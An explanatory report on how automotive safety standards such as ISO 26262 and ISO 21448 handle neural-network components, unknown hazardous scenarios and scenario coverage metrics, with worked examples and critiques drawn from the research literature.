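# How industrial AI safety standards handle learned components, and what frontier AI governance can reuse

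## Why did existing safety standards not fit learned components?

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how a manufacturer should design, test and maintain a product so that the danger to people stays within limits society accepts. Makers of cars, aircraft and machines have used such standards for decades, and most were developed for hardware and for software that engineers write line by line. Many products now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) classifies a component as programmed even if a tool generated its code, and counts only trained models as learned. Standards bodies have since written new documents for products that contain trained models, mostly for cars. The problem extends beyond cars because general-purpose AI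 (models that can do many kinds of task and that people use in ways the developer did not choose) also gets its behaviour from training.

ISO 21448, a car standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm arising from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In this field, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk, and a risk is unreasonable if society would not accept it in the given context. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a whole system to fail, according to the definition reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*.

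Suppose a self-driving car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in its camera images. (A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training.) A woman crosses the road in front of a low sun, and glare washes out most of the contrast around her. The network detects no one, so the car does not brake, even though nothing in it is broken. The camera works, the chip computes correctly and the software runs exactly as built.

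### The chain from hazard to code

The older approach to such a car comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a generic standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission that other industries also adapt. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guideline volume of ISO 26262, explains why car makers needed their own version. IEC 61508 is designed around something like an industrial plant, where safety functions can sit in a separate protection system beside the ordinary controls. A car often has no such separate system, so its safety depends on how the steering and brake controls behave.

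Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The team lists what the vehicle could do wrong, and in which situations, and rates each hazardous event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). Exposure, the likelihood of being in the situation, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

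A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The table is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower total gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ISO 26262 requires nothing beyond ordinary quality processes. If the team rates a failure to brake for a pedestrian as S3, E4 and C3, the total is ten and the level is D.

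Every event with an ASIL gets at least one safety goal, which engineers then refine into increasingly detailed requirements. The guideline volume gives the example of an airbag. The hazard is that the bag inflates when it should not, so the safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that calls for it. The functional safety concept can require a redundant check that the car is in a collision. The technical safety concept can then specify two independent accelerometers pointing along different axes and two firing circuits that must both close for the bag to inflate. Hardware and software requirements follow, and programmers write code to meet the software requirements.

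Engineers draw the process as a V. Requirements get more detailed down the left side, and tests go up the right side, with each level of testing checking the matching level of requirements. For some tests, engineers also measure how much of the code is executed. For example, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines branch coverage as the percentage of branches in the program's control flow that a test executes. An assessor can trace any hazard to particular lines of code and their test results, or trace a line of code back to the hazard it guards against. Engineers call this traceability, and the links later become part of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

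ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for software it mostly prescribes rigorous development and doesn't require anyone to measure how often the finished software is wrong. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the underlying principle that developing software with adequate rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

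### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The left side of the V assumes a complete specification, and Salay and Czarnecki ask what that would be for recognising a pedestrian. It is hard to write rules for this because a pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, carrying a mattress or standing half hidden behind a van. People learn such categories partly from examples, which is why developers use machine learning for this task.

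Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot serve as the specification, because it is a finite and possibly unrepresentative sample of the possibly infinite set of inputs that a specification covers. Dangerous cases tend to be rare, so a training set can contain thousands of examples of people in flat daylight but only a handful in front of a low sun. Successful training also doesn't verify the component, because training fits the model to those same examples.

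Engineers can still write part of the specification for a learned component. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement that can be traced to a hazard. Engineers can also specify what data to collect and impose partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. But they can't fully specify which pixels count as a pedestrian. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 also presupposes exhaustive requirements. That seems too strong, because ISO 21448 explicitly includes incomplete specification among the causes of danger it addresses.

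Even if the team writes a precise requirement, such as detecting an adult at 40 metres in low sun, they can't trace it to a function that someone can read, as they could in a conventional program. They can trace it only to the network's weights, all of which also serve every other requirement. Borg, Englund and Durán (2017), in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, described the problem as one of traces that end in deep neural networks. Code coverage also becomes uninformative. A typical image network performs the same sequence of operations on every picture, so testing it on a single photograph could exercise every branch of the program while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles glare.

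Repairs suffer from the same difficulty. A programmer can correct one function and leave the others alone, whereas retraining on more glare pictures can change the network's behaviour on any input. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a different result even when the data stay the same, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Similarly, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) says that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task, changes the weights and so invalidates whatever engineers had shown about the model before. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, might restore some traceability, but *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found no proof that the explanations were complete enough for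 this purpose.

Salay and Czarnecki assessed how many of ISO 26262's software methods still apply to learned components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, about three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but 97% of the testing methods still do. Much of the work once done by inspection therefore has to be done by testing, which requires someone to define the correct answers.

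The remaining mismatch concerns the idea of a fault. ISO 26262 treats the intended function as safe and danger as the result of departures from it, where a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure. The case of the woman in the glare falls outside this sequence because it doesn't begin with a fault.

ISO 21448 offers a different explanation. The network's weakness in low contrast is a functional insufficiency, a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can cause danger even when nothing is broken. The low sun is the triggering condition, the specific part of the scenario that activates the weakness. Together they produce a wrong output (no pedestrian), which leads to hazardous behaviour (no braking). ISO says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

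ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or specification. In 2017 Salay and colleagues took a similar view. They treated a poor training set or a badly chosen network structure as a fault, and the resulting wrong output for some input as an ordinary failure that existing analyses could handle. The boundary is also unclear for sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a firmware crash to ISO 26262 and scattering by airborne particles to ISO 21448, but a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both.

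The distinction still matters because engineers look for a fault in order to remove it, while a trained model usually keeps some error rate even after everyone has done their job properly. The error rate on the road may also differ from the rate measured on test pictures. Somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable, and a method that relies on rigorous development helps little with that decision.

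### A perception part rated as harmless

Every automated driving system short of full automation has a limited operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. The manufacturer could address the glare problem by excluding low sun from the ODD, but then something has to detect low sun, and that may be another learned component.

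Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, work through a case of this kind. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and the driver remains responsible throughout. Perception software checks whether the car is on a motorway. When the car is on a similar road nearby, the software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The system then offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts and lets go of the wheel. If the system then computes a wrong path, the car could leave its lane and hit another vehicle or an object.

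The engineers first assessed this situation under ISO 26262. They rated it S2 for severity, meaning serious injury is possible, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The ratings total six, which gives a result of QM (quality management), so the standard requires no special treatment of the component. The analysis adds that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. The engineers then assessed the same situation under ISO 21448 and again arrived at S2 and C2, but the first screening under this standard does not consider exposure. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety measures.

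The paper refers to case studies, but this is one hypothetical worked example. It reports no crash and no measured error rate. To show what would follow, the engineers assume that the residual risk is too high. The example does show that a QM rating can rest partly on factors unrelated to how good the classifier is. Here, the rating came partly from low exposure (at E4 the same event would have reached ASIL B), and its justification relied on an attentive driver, who may not know that the car's prompt to let go of the wheel was a mistake.

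Their sample requirements also rely heavily on the rest of the system. They allow the classifier one false answer per ten hours of operation, while the sample target for the whole function is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the classifier could give 1,000 false answers over that distance, and other safeguards, or luck, would have to keep 999 of them from leading to an undesired event. The engineers offer the requirements as a proof of concept, so they are not evidence of industry practice.

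### The standards and their status in late 2026

ISO 26262 is under revision, but it looks likely to remain limited to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The working draft of a third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, whose comment period closed in March 2026, keeps that limit. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and is working on a replacement. UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. As of June 2026, its latest edition was still the third, published in 2023.

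ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, is the newest of the four and is changing the most. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard needs. ISO 21448 began the same way in 2019 and became an international standard three years later. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* as the first part of a full ISO 8800 series. A companion technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June.

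*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes ISO 34502 as a framework for evaluating safety scenario by scenario, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as a safety framework for whole automated driving systems. Each of these standards and specifications is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes it binding.

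| Document | Subject | Current edition | Kind of document | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety, all industries | Second, 2010 | International standard | Yes |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | Second, 2018; under revision | International standard | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Danger without faults in road vehicles | First, 2022; under revision | International standard | Yes |
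| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based safety evaluation | First, 2022 | International standard | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third, 2023 | Standard from a US body | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, 2024; under revision | Publicly available specification | Yes |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of automated driving systems | First, 2025 | Technical specification | Yes |
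| ISO/TR 25016 | Applying ISO/PAS 8800 to car use cases | In preparation | Technical report | Yes |

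## How does ISO 21448 deal with dangerous scenarios nobody has foreseen?

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, such as a pedestrian detector's weakness in low sun. Engineers can work on a weakness they know about, but a car will also meet situations that nobody on the team imagined. The standard requires developers to search for dangerous scenarios before release and to argue that the risk from the scenarios they didn't find is low enough.

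### From a misread road sign to a crash

In ISO's example, a car brakes on a highway because its automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. ISO doesn't specify it, but it might be a bend that puts the sign straight in front of the car. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, or an algorithm that misclassifies objects.

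When the triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the perception part detects a vehicle that isn't there. ISO calls a wrong result from a single part an output insufficiency. It contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, which in this case brakes on a clear road. The braking creates a hazard because a car behind could run into it. If a car is following closely, the hazard and the situation together make a hazardous event. Harm occurs if the driver behind can't stop in time and someone gets hurt.

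The same mistake would hurt nobody on an empty highway, so ISO treats the following car as a contributing factor rather than the source of the harm. Engineers can reduce the risk by improving the classifier, checking its output against a second sensor, or limiting how hard the system may brake. The braking limit makes a collision less severe even if the car still misreads the sign.

Some accidents happen only when two insufficiencies occur together. In another of ISO's examples, a highway assistant follows a wrong path while a camera fails to detect that the driver is inattentive. Each insufficiency has its own triggering condition, and harm occurs only if both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive. A team that tests the steering and the camera separately could miss the combination. The specification can also be insufficient. If it leaves out an uncommon road sign, the car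 may mishandle the sign even though every part meets its requirements.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) finds this model too coarse for AI perception because it doesn't describe how errors unfold over time. If a detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the car can compensate by braking harder a moment later, but it will hit the obstacle if the detector keeps missing it.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues identify a more basic gap in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether brief, mild and unnecessary braking is hazardous. In practice, the standard lets developers specify for themselves the physical values at which a behaviour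 becomes hazardous.

### Foreseeable misuse is covered, abuse is not

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or an accident more severe. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep instead of supervising the car and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car is driving itself.

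The definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use intended to cause harm. The scope also excludes any deliberate action that clearly violates the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), the draft circulated for voting, gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Cyberattacks are outside the scope too, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers them.

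ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers, or to hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from a laser scanner. It covers electric shock, fire and similar dangers only if the intended function directly causes them. It is also not meant for existing functions, such as airbags, that have well-established safety methods.

The line between misuse and abuse can decide whether a system passes. The forerunner of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), describes a lane-keeping system that warns drivers who let go of the wheel. In a long test drive, only intentional alterations to the steering wheel could fool the sensor. *Road vehicles* classes such alterations as abuse and concludes that the residual risk is acceptable. Excluding abuse keeps the task manageable for a car maker, but the same exclusion would leave out much of what people fear from general-purpose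 AI.

### The four areas

A scenario describes how a situation on the road develops over time. Developers sort scenarios into four areas by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the team knows about them. The following describes what the team does with each area, based on the 2019 text and on the summary of the current edition in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024).

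| Area | Scenarios | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keeps or enlarges this area |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluates the risk, and changes or restricts the function until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Searches for these scenarios and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing |

The misread road sign is an unknown unsafe scenario (ISO's current term is "unknown hazardous scenario") in Area 3 until someone notices it. Once a test car brakes for the sign, the scenario moves to Area 2. If engineers then correct the classifier, it moves to Area 1. A good search can therefore make Area 2 grow for a while, which doesn't mean that the car is getting worse.

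The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of Area 3 as the original feature of this approach. In the first version, published in 2019, ISO asked developers to shrink Area 3 as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". In the current edition, ISO asks them to reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in unknown scenarios to an acceptable level, so a team can't meet the goal through effort alone.

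Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area stands for the number of scenarios in it, not for their risk. A car with 1,000 unknown weaknesses, each of which makes it brake wrongly once in ten billion kilometres, will brake wrongly once in ten million kilometres overall. A car with a single unknown weakness that shows up every 100,000 kilometres will brake wrongly a hundred times as often.

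Which area a scenario falls into also depends on the vehicle. One manufacturer's classifier may misread a sign that another's reads correctly, so the industry can't rely on one shared list of dangerous scenarios. Retraining a learned component may change the sorting even for the same vehicle.

### From specification to operation

Clauses 5 to 12 follow the order of development work, and engineers return to the start whenever they change the design. The 2019 version applies these steps to an emergency brake that uses radar to measure the distance to an obstacle ahead. The current edition keeps the order and adds Clause 13.

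Under Clause 5, the team describes what the function should do, in what conditions, how the design achieves it and which limitations the team already knows about. Under Clause 6, it considers what the vehicle could do wrong, without considering the causes. The radar brake could trigger emergency braking for no reason on a busy road, which could lead to a rear-end collision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that this analysis also has to look beyond the operational design domain.

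If each resulting hazard is either harmless or controllable in general, the team can stop there. Otherwise it sets an acceptance criterion, which states in numbers or words how much risk counts as reasonable. This yes-or-no screening ignores exposure. Putze and colleagues see it as a step back from the graded ratings of ISO 26262 and object that ISO gives no general reason for it.

In Clause 7, the team looks for causes. It can start from a known limitation and ask which scenarios would expose it, or start from an environment and ask which limitations it would expose. For the radar brake, the 2019 example lists manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans, all of which can return an echo that looks like an obstacle. That version also includes less obvious triggers, such as a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors.

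The team then judges whether the system responds acceptably to the triggering conditions. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, because a risk that is low on average can still be high for some people. In 2019 ISO gave the example of a structure that always makes the car brake too hard. Few cars in the fleet may ever pass it, but people who live nearby might pass it every day.

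If the risk is too high, Clause 8 calls for changes. Engineers can improve the sensors or algorithms, restrict the function, hand control back to the driver or guard against misuse. The 2019 version describes a case similar to that of the woman in the glare. When the afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car continues on radar and other sensors, but the function has less authority over the vehicle. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system alerts the driver to take over. For the radar brake, the engineers limit how hard and how long it can brake.

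Clause 9 covers test planning. The team chooses its methods and sets validation targets, which are test results that would show, with stated confidence, that the car meets an acceptance criterion. The team also has to consider whether the tests cover enough of the relevant scenarios, though ISO provides no measure for that.

Under Clause 10, the team tests the sensors, the planning algorithm, the actuators and the complete vehicle in known scenarios. In the radar example, the engineers eliminate every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can. They accept the remaining risk because they assume that a can rarely rolls in front of a car. The example includes no figure for how often this happens, so the engineers are relying on judgement. The example also shows that the standard allows a manufacturer to release a car with a known unsafe scenario if the risk is low enough.

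Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios. Under Clause 12, reviewers then examine all the evidence and recommend whether to release the function. In the 2019 version, they can recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. If testing has revealed behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event, the developer needs evidence that the risk is still not unreasonable.

Clause 13 covers the period after release. The manufacturer has to define a monitoring process before release. It then has to reconsider the risk if new triggering conditions emerge or an assumption changes, for instance because of new traffic rules.

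### Ways of searching

One method that ISO 21448 names for finding unforeseen scenarios on paper is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so the analysis doesn't have to start from a broken part. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to those losses. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback.

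For each command, the analysts check whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

A command to brake on a clear road, for example, is dangerous if another car is close behind. The analysts then ask what could make the controller detect an obstacle that isn't there, and they might think of a misread sign or an echo from a manhole cover. The fixed questions make it harder to overlook a whole class of errors, but the analysts still have to think of specific causes such as the misread sign.

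The 2024 German paper *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* notes that Annex B.4 of the standard illustrates parts of a system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and tries the method on an autonomous vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima complain that ISO 21448 provides no concrete method for finding insufficiencies in a system's architecture. That complaint seems somewhat too strong given Annex B.4, but the annex is optional guidance.

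Czarnecki and Kuwajima begin with a simpler technique, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which analysts apply words such as "no", "less" and "more" to an intended action. For braking, this yields not braking when the car needs to, braking too little and braking too hard.

Testing can reveal causes that no analyst has thought of. Engineers can systematically or randomly vary the parameters of a simulated scenario, such as the speed of a car that cuts in. The 2019 version also suggests feeding the system odd inputs, including flipped camera images and false radar targets. But simulation can only vary what somebody has modelled, which is a reason to test on real roads too. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO's recommended methods for unknown scenarios include exploratory driving in real traffic and long-term fleet tests.

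Developers have recently begun using language models to propose unusual scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that turns these proposals into simulator layouts and runs the navigation software in them. If the software violates a safety boundary, the system flags an Area 3 scenario, though strictly the scenario is now in Area 2 because the developer knows about it. The layouts use a simplified grid of symbols instead of realistic images, so they suit triggers such as a blocked view or a narrow passage. The search would probably miss a weakness that depends on how glare affects individual pixels.

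Customers' cars are another source of data, because an on-board recorder can capture scenarios in which the car made an emergency manoeuvre or the driver unexpectedly took over. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that manufacturers can collect this information only in customers' vehicles. Their project aims to use such recordings to estimate how often each kind of scenario occurs in ordinary traffic, but in 2024 they had not yet decided how to represent the statistics.

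### Clause 11 and the size of Area 3

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from unknown unsafe scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Together, their tests and analyses must also represent the range of scenarios the car may meet. The clause fills about three of the 181 pages in the published standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022). In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) count 16 suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk.

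The developer has to choose among the methods, decide how much testing to do and justify the result. Putze and colleagues observe that binding "shall" statements appear only in the short list of objectives at the start of each clause, and that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require anyone to quantify risk. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, reviewed a draft before 2022. In *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, its reviewers welcomed the emphasis on virtual testing but found no details on how to combine it with test tracks and real driving, a combination they considered crucial.

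This freedom matters because regulators rely on the standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues report that a German ordinance on autonomous driving treats compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The standard's wording may change, since ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026.

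The main criticism is that nobody can observe how large Area 3 is. A team can count the dangerous scenarios it has found, but it can't tell from that count how many are left. If a month of searching turns up nothing new, there may be little left to find, or the team may be searching the same places. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 offers no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are, and no metric for how completely a set of tests covers the real world. Without these, they argue, manufacturers can't tell when a car is ready for release.

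To see whether research had filled the gap, they screened 892 articles and analysed the 159 on generating driving scenarios for tests. They concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements. Their search only included articles through 2022, so the finding doesn't cover newer techniques such as language models.

Under ISO 21448, the developer has to show that the risk is low, but doesn't need to know how many scenarios there are. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the developer evaluates known scenarios one by one and uses statistical testing for unknown ones. For example, if a car drives a very long distance in representative traffic and hardly ever brakes without a reason, then false braking from all causes combined must be rare, including causes nobody has identified.

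This is sound in principle, but it depends on the test drives resembling the traffic customers will meet. Betschinske and colleagues also write that the usual calculation leads to infeasible test distances for highly automated cars. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all the published methods they examined for reducing the effort, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

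An average over many kilometres can also hide unequal risk. Clause 7 protects specific road users only from known scenarios. A detector that always misses one rare type of wheelchair could pass a long test drive without encountering one, and the people who use that wheelchair would bear all the risk.

Monitoring under Clause 13 can correct some of these errors, because the manufacturer has to keep checking whether its estimate of the residual risk was accurate. But by then customers are already driving the car, and some of the unknown scenarios will be discovered when customers encounter them.

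## When have enough scenarios been covered?

ISO 21448 provides no measure of scenario coverage, but other standards and several research groups have proposed ways to measure it. These methods all start with a fixed vocabulary for describing the driving environment, because a team can't count scenarios until it has decided what makes two of them different.

### From a road to a list of tests

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides the vocabulary for the operational design domain (ODD), arranging driving conditions as a tree with three main branches. Scenery means everything that stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include rain, wind, airborne particles and illumination. Dynamic elements are the moving road users, including the car itself. A manufacturer goes through the tree and states which conditions its car should handle.

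The standard requires developers to compare their test scenarios with this description, but it lets them choose how detailed the description is. One developer might list "rain" as a single condition, while another lists drizzle and cloudbursts separately. The first developer would need fewer tests to cover its list.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds parameters, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and gives a range for each. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so the car might be travelling at 100 km/h when another cuts in 30 metres ahead at 80 km/h. A simulator or test track can run only concrete scenarios, and there are infinitely many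 of them because speeds and distances vary continuously.

The association sets the ranges from real traffic. For cut-ins on Japanese highways, analysts extracted cases in which a slower car moved over from the next lane no more than 100 metres ahead. The difference in speed was related to the gap, while the sideways speed was largely independent of the other parameters. The analysts could therefore estimate how often any combination occurs by multiplying the joint frequency of its speed difference and gap by the frequency of its sideways speed.

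Combinations that occur more often than a chosen frequency count as "reasonably foreseeable". This matters legally because UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review in the journal *Vehicles*, describes one method that treats the range containing 99% of the distribution as reasonably foreseeable.

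ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) turns these ideas into a test process for automated driving on limited-access highways. The team looks for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and builds a catalogue of critical scenarios that each contain at least one. It then derives a representative set of tests to argue "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". The analysis covers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and leaves the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning algorithm to a separate analysis of the system. Regulators can therefore reuse one catalogue for many cars, but it won't include triggers specific to one manufacturer's network, such as the misread road sign.

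### Ticking off attributes

The *Vehicles* review sorts scenario metrics into six types. Coverage is how much of the ODD a set of scenarios spans, completeness is whether each description contains enough detail, and diversity is how much the scenarios differ. Exposure is how often a scenario occurs in traffic, criticality is how dangerous it is, and complexity is how demanding it is.

The review repeats two requirements for a coverage measure that Rob Alexander and colleagues at the University of York proposed in 2015. The measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven doesn't meet these requirements because it has no upper limit. The number of failures found doesn't meet them either, because nobody knows how many failures there are in total.

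The simplest qualifying measure checks which attributes appear in the scenarios. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch institute TNO, tried it on drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The recordings contain more than 100,000 vehicles and 40,000 km of driving. The researchers' software extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cutting in and overtaking, and labelled them with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

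For each pairing of a tag with a category, the measure counts scenarios up to a chosen cap. It then divides the total by the maximum possible if every pairing reached the cap. Coverage was 100% with a cap of ten but lower with a cap of 100, partly because the recordings contained few examples of rare manoeuvres. Only 819 scenarios showed a car merging into an occupied lane, and a surrounding vehicle changed lane to the left in only 13 of those.

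A full score means that every attribute has occurred in every category. The attributes may still never have occurred together.

### Combinations of attributes

Suppose a team describes each test by five attributes with four values each.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Midday sun, overcast, low sun, night |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow, gravel |
| Other road user | Car, motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian |
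| Direction of that road user | From the left, from the right, same direction, oncoming |
| Speed of the car | 20, 40, 60, 80 km/h |

Five attributes with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Covering every value at least once takes four tests. Pairwise coverage, which requires every combination of values from any two attributes to occur in at least one test, takes 16. The five attributes form ten pairs with 16 combinations of values each, so there are 160 to cover, and each test covers ten. Sixteen tests are enough if none of these combinations occurs twice, and such an arrangement exists.

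If the detector misses pedestrians whenever the sun is low, the failure depends on two values, and the 16 tests are certain to include that combination. But if it fails only when a wet road also reflects the light, the failure depends on three values. The 16 tests contain 160 of the 640 combinations of three values, so they would miss three quarters of the possible failures of this kind. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 tests, and covering every combination of four takes 256.

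The team could run all 1,024 tests and still miss a failure. If every low-sun test puts the sun ten degrees above the horizon, the team won't find a failure that occurs only at three degrees. The tests may also miss a failure that depends on the colour of the pedestrian's coat, which isn't one of the five attributes.

Real driving has far more attributes. When a car ahead brakes and the automated car has to swerve, the Japanese framework classifies cases by which of five spaces around it are occupied, and this alone gives 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Some measures avoid such large numbers by ignoring combinations. The *Vehicles* review describes one ODD coverage measure that checks each continuous parameter separately, so it could report full coverage for tests that never combine high speed with a short gap.

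### How much real driving the catalogue explains

A team can also measure how much recorded traffic the catalogue describes. De Gelder and colleagues found that at least one of their ten categories applied about 75% of the time in the German recordings. The rest of the time, there was either no other vehicle or none that matched a category. Adding one category, for a car with no vehicle ahead, raised coverage to 100%.

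That jump suggests the score is easy to manipulate, as the researchers themselves warn. A category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would cover every moment of motorway traffic without describing what the other vehicles did. Software that wrongly detects scenarios can also inflate the score. A stricter version measures the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane within ten metres ahead, and it dropped substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes.

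Other researchers look for saturation, the point at which more driving stops producing anything new. One approach in the *Vehicles* review is to count distinct sequences of manoeuvres, on the expectation that the number will level off as more driving is recorded. Nobody knows in advance where it will level off, so a team can't say whether it has found half of the sequences or nearly all. Another approach estimates that limit by assuming that coverage grows along a particular curve (a cumulative Weibull distribution), so the resulting coverage percentage is only as reliable as that assumption. Researchers can also use the rate at which new types of scenario still appear to help estimate the remaining risk.

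### Weighting by frequency or danger

The measures so far count common and rare scenarios equally. Weighting by exposure corrects this, but it can hide rare dangers. Suppose a team tests nine of the ten categories in the German recordings and skips merging into an occupied lane. Its coverage is 90% if every category counts equally, but 99.7% if categories are weighted by how often they occurred.

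The 99% range for foreseeable parameters has a similar weakness. The recordings contain 2,992 cut-ins, so a range covering 99% of them would leave out about 30. That is roughly one for every 1,300 km of driving, which is not rare for a fleet of cars.

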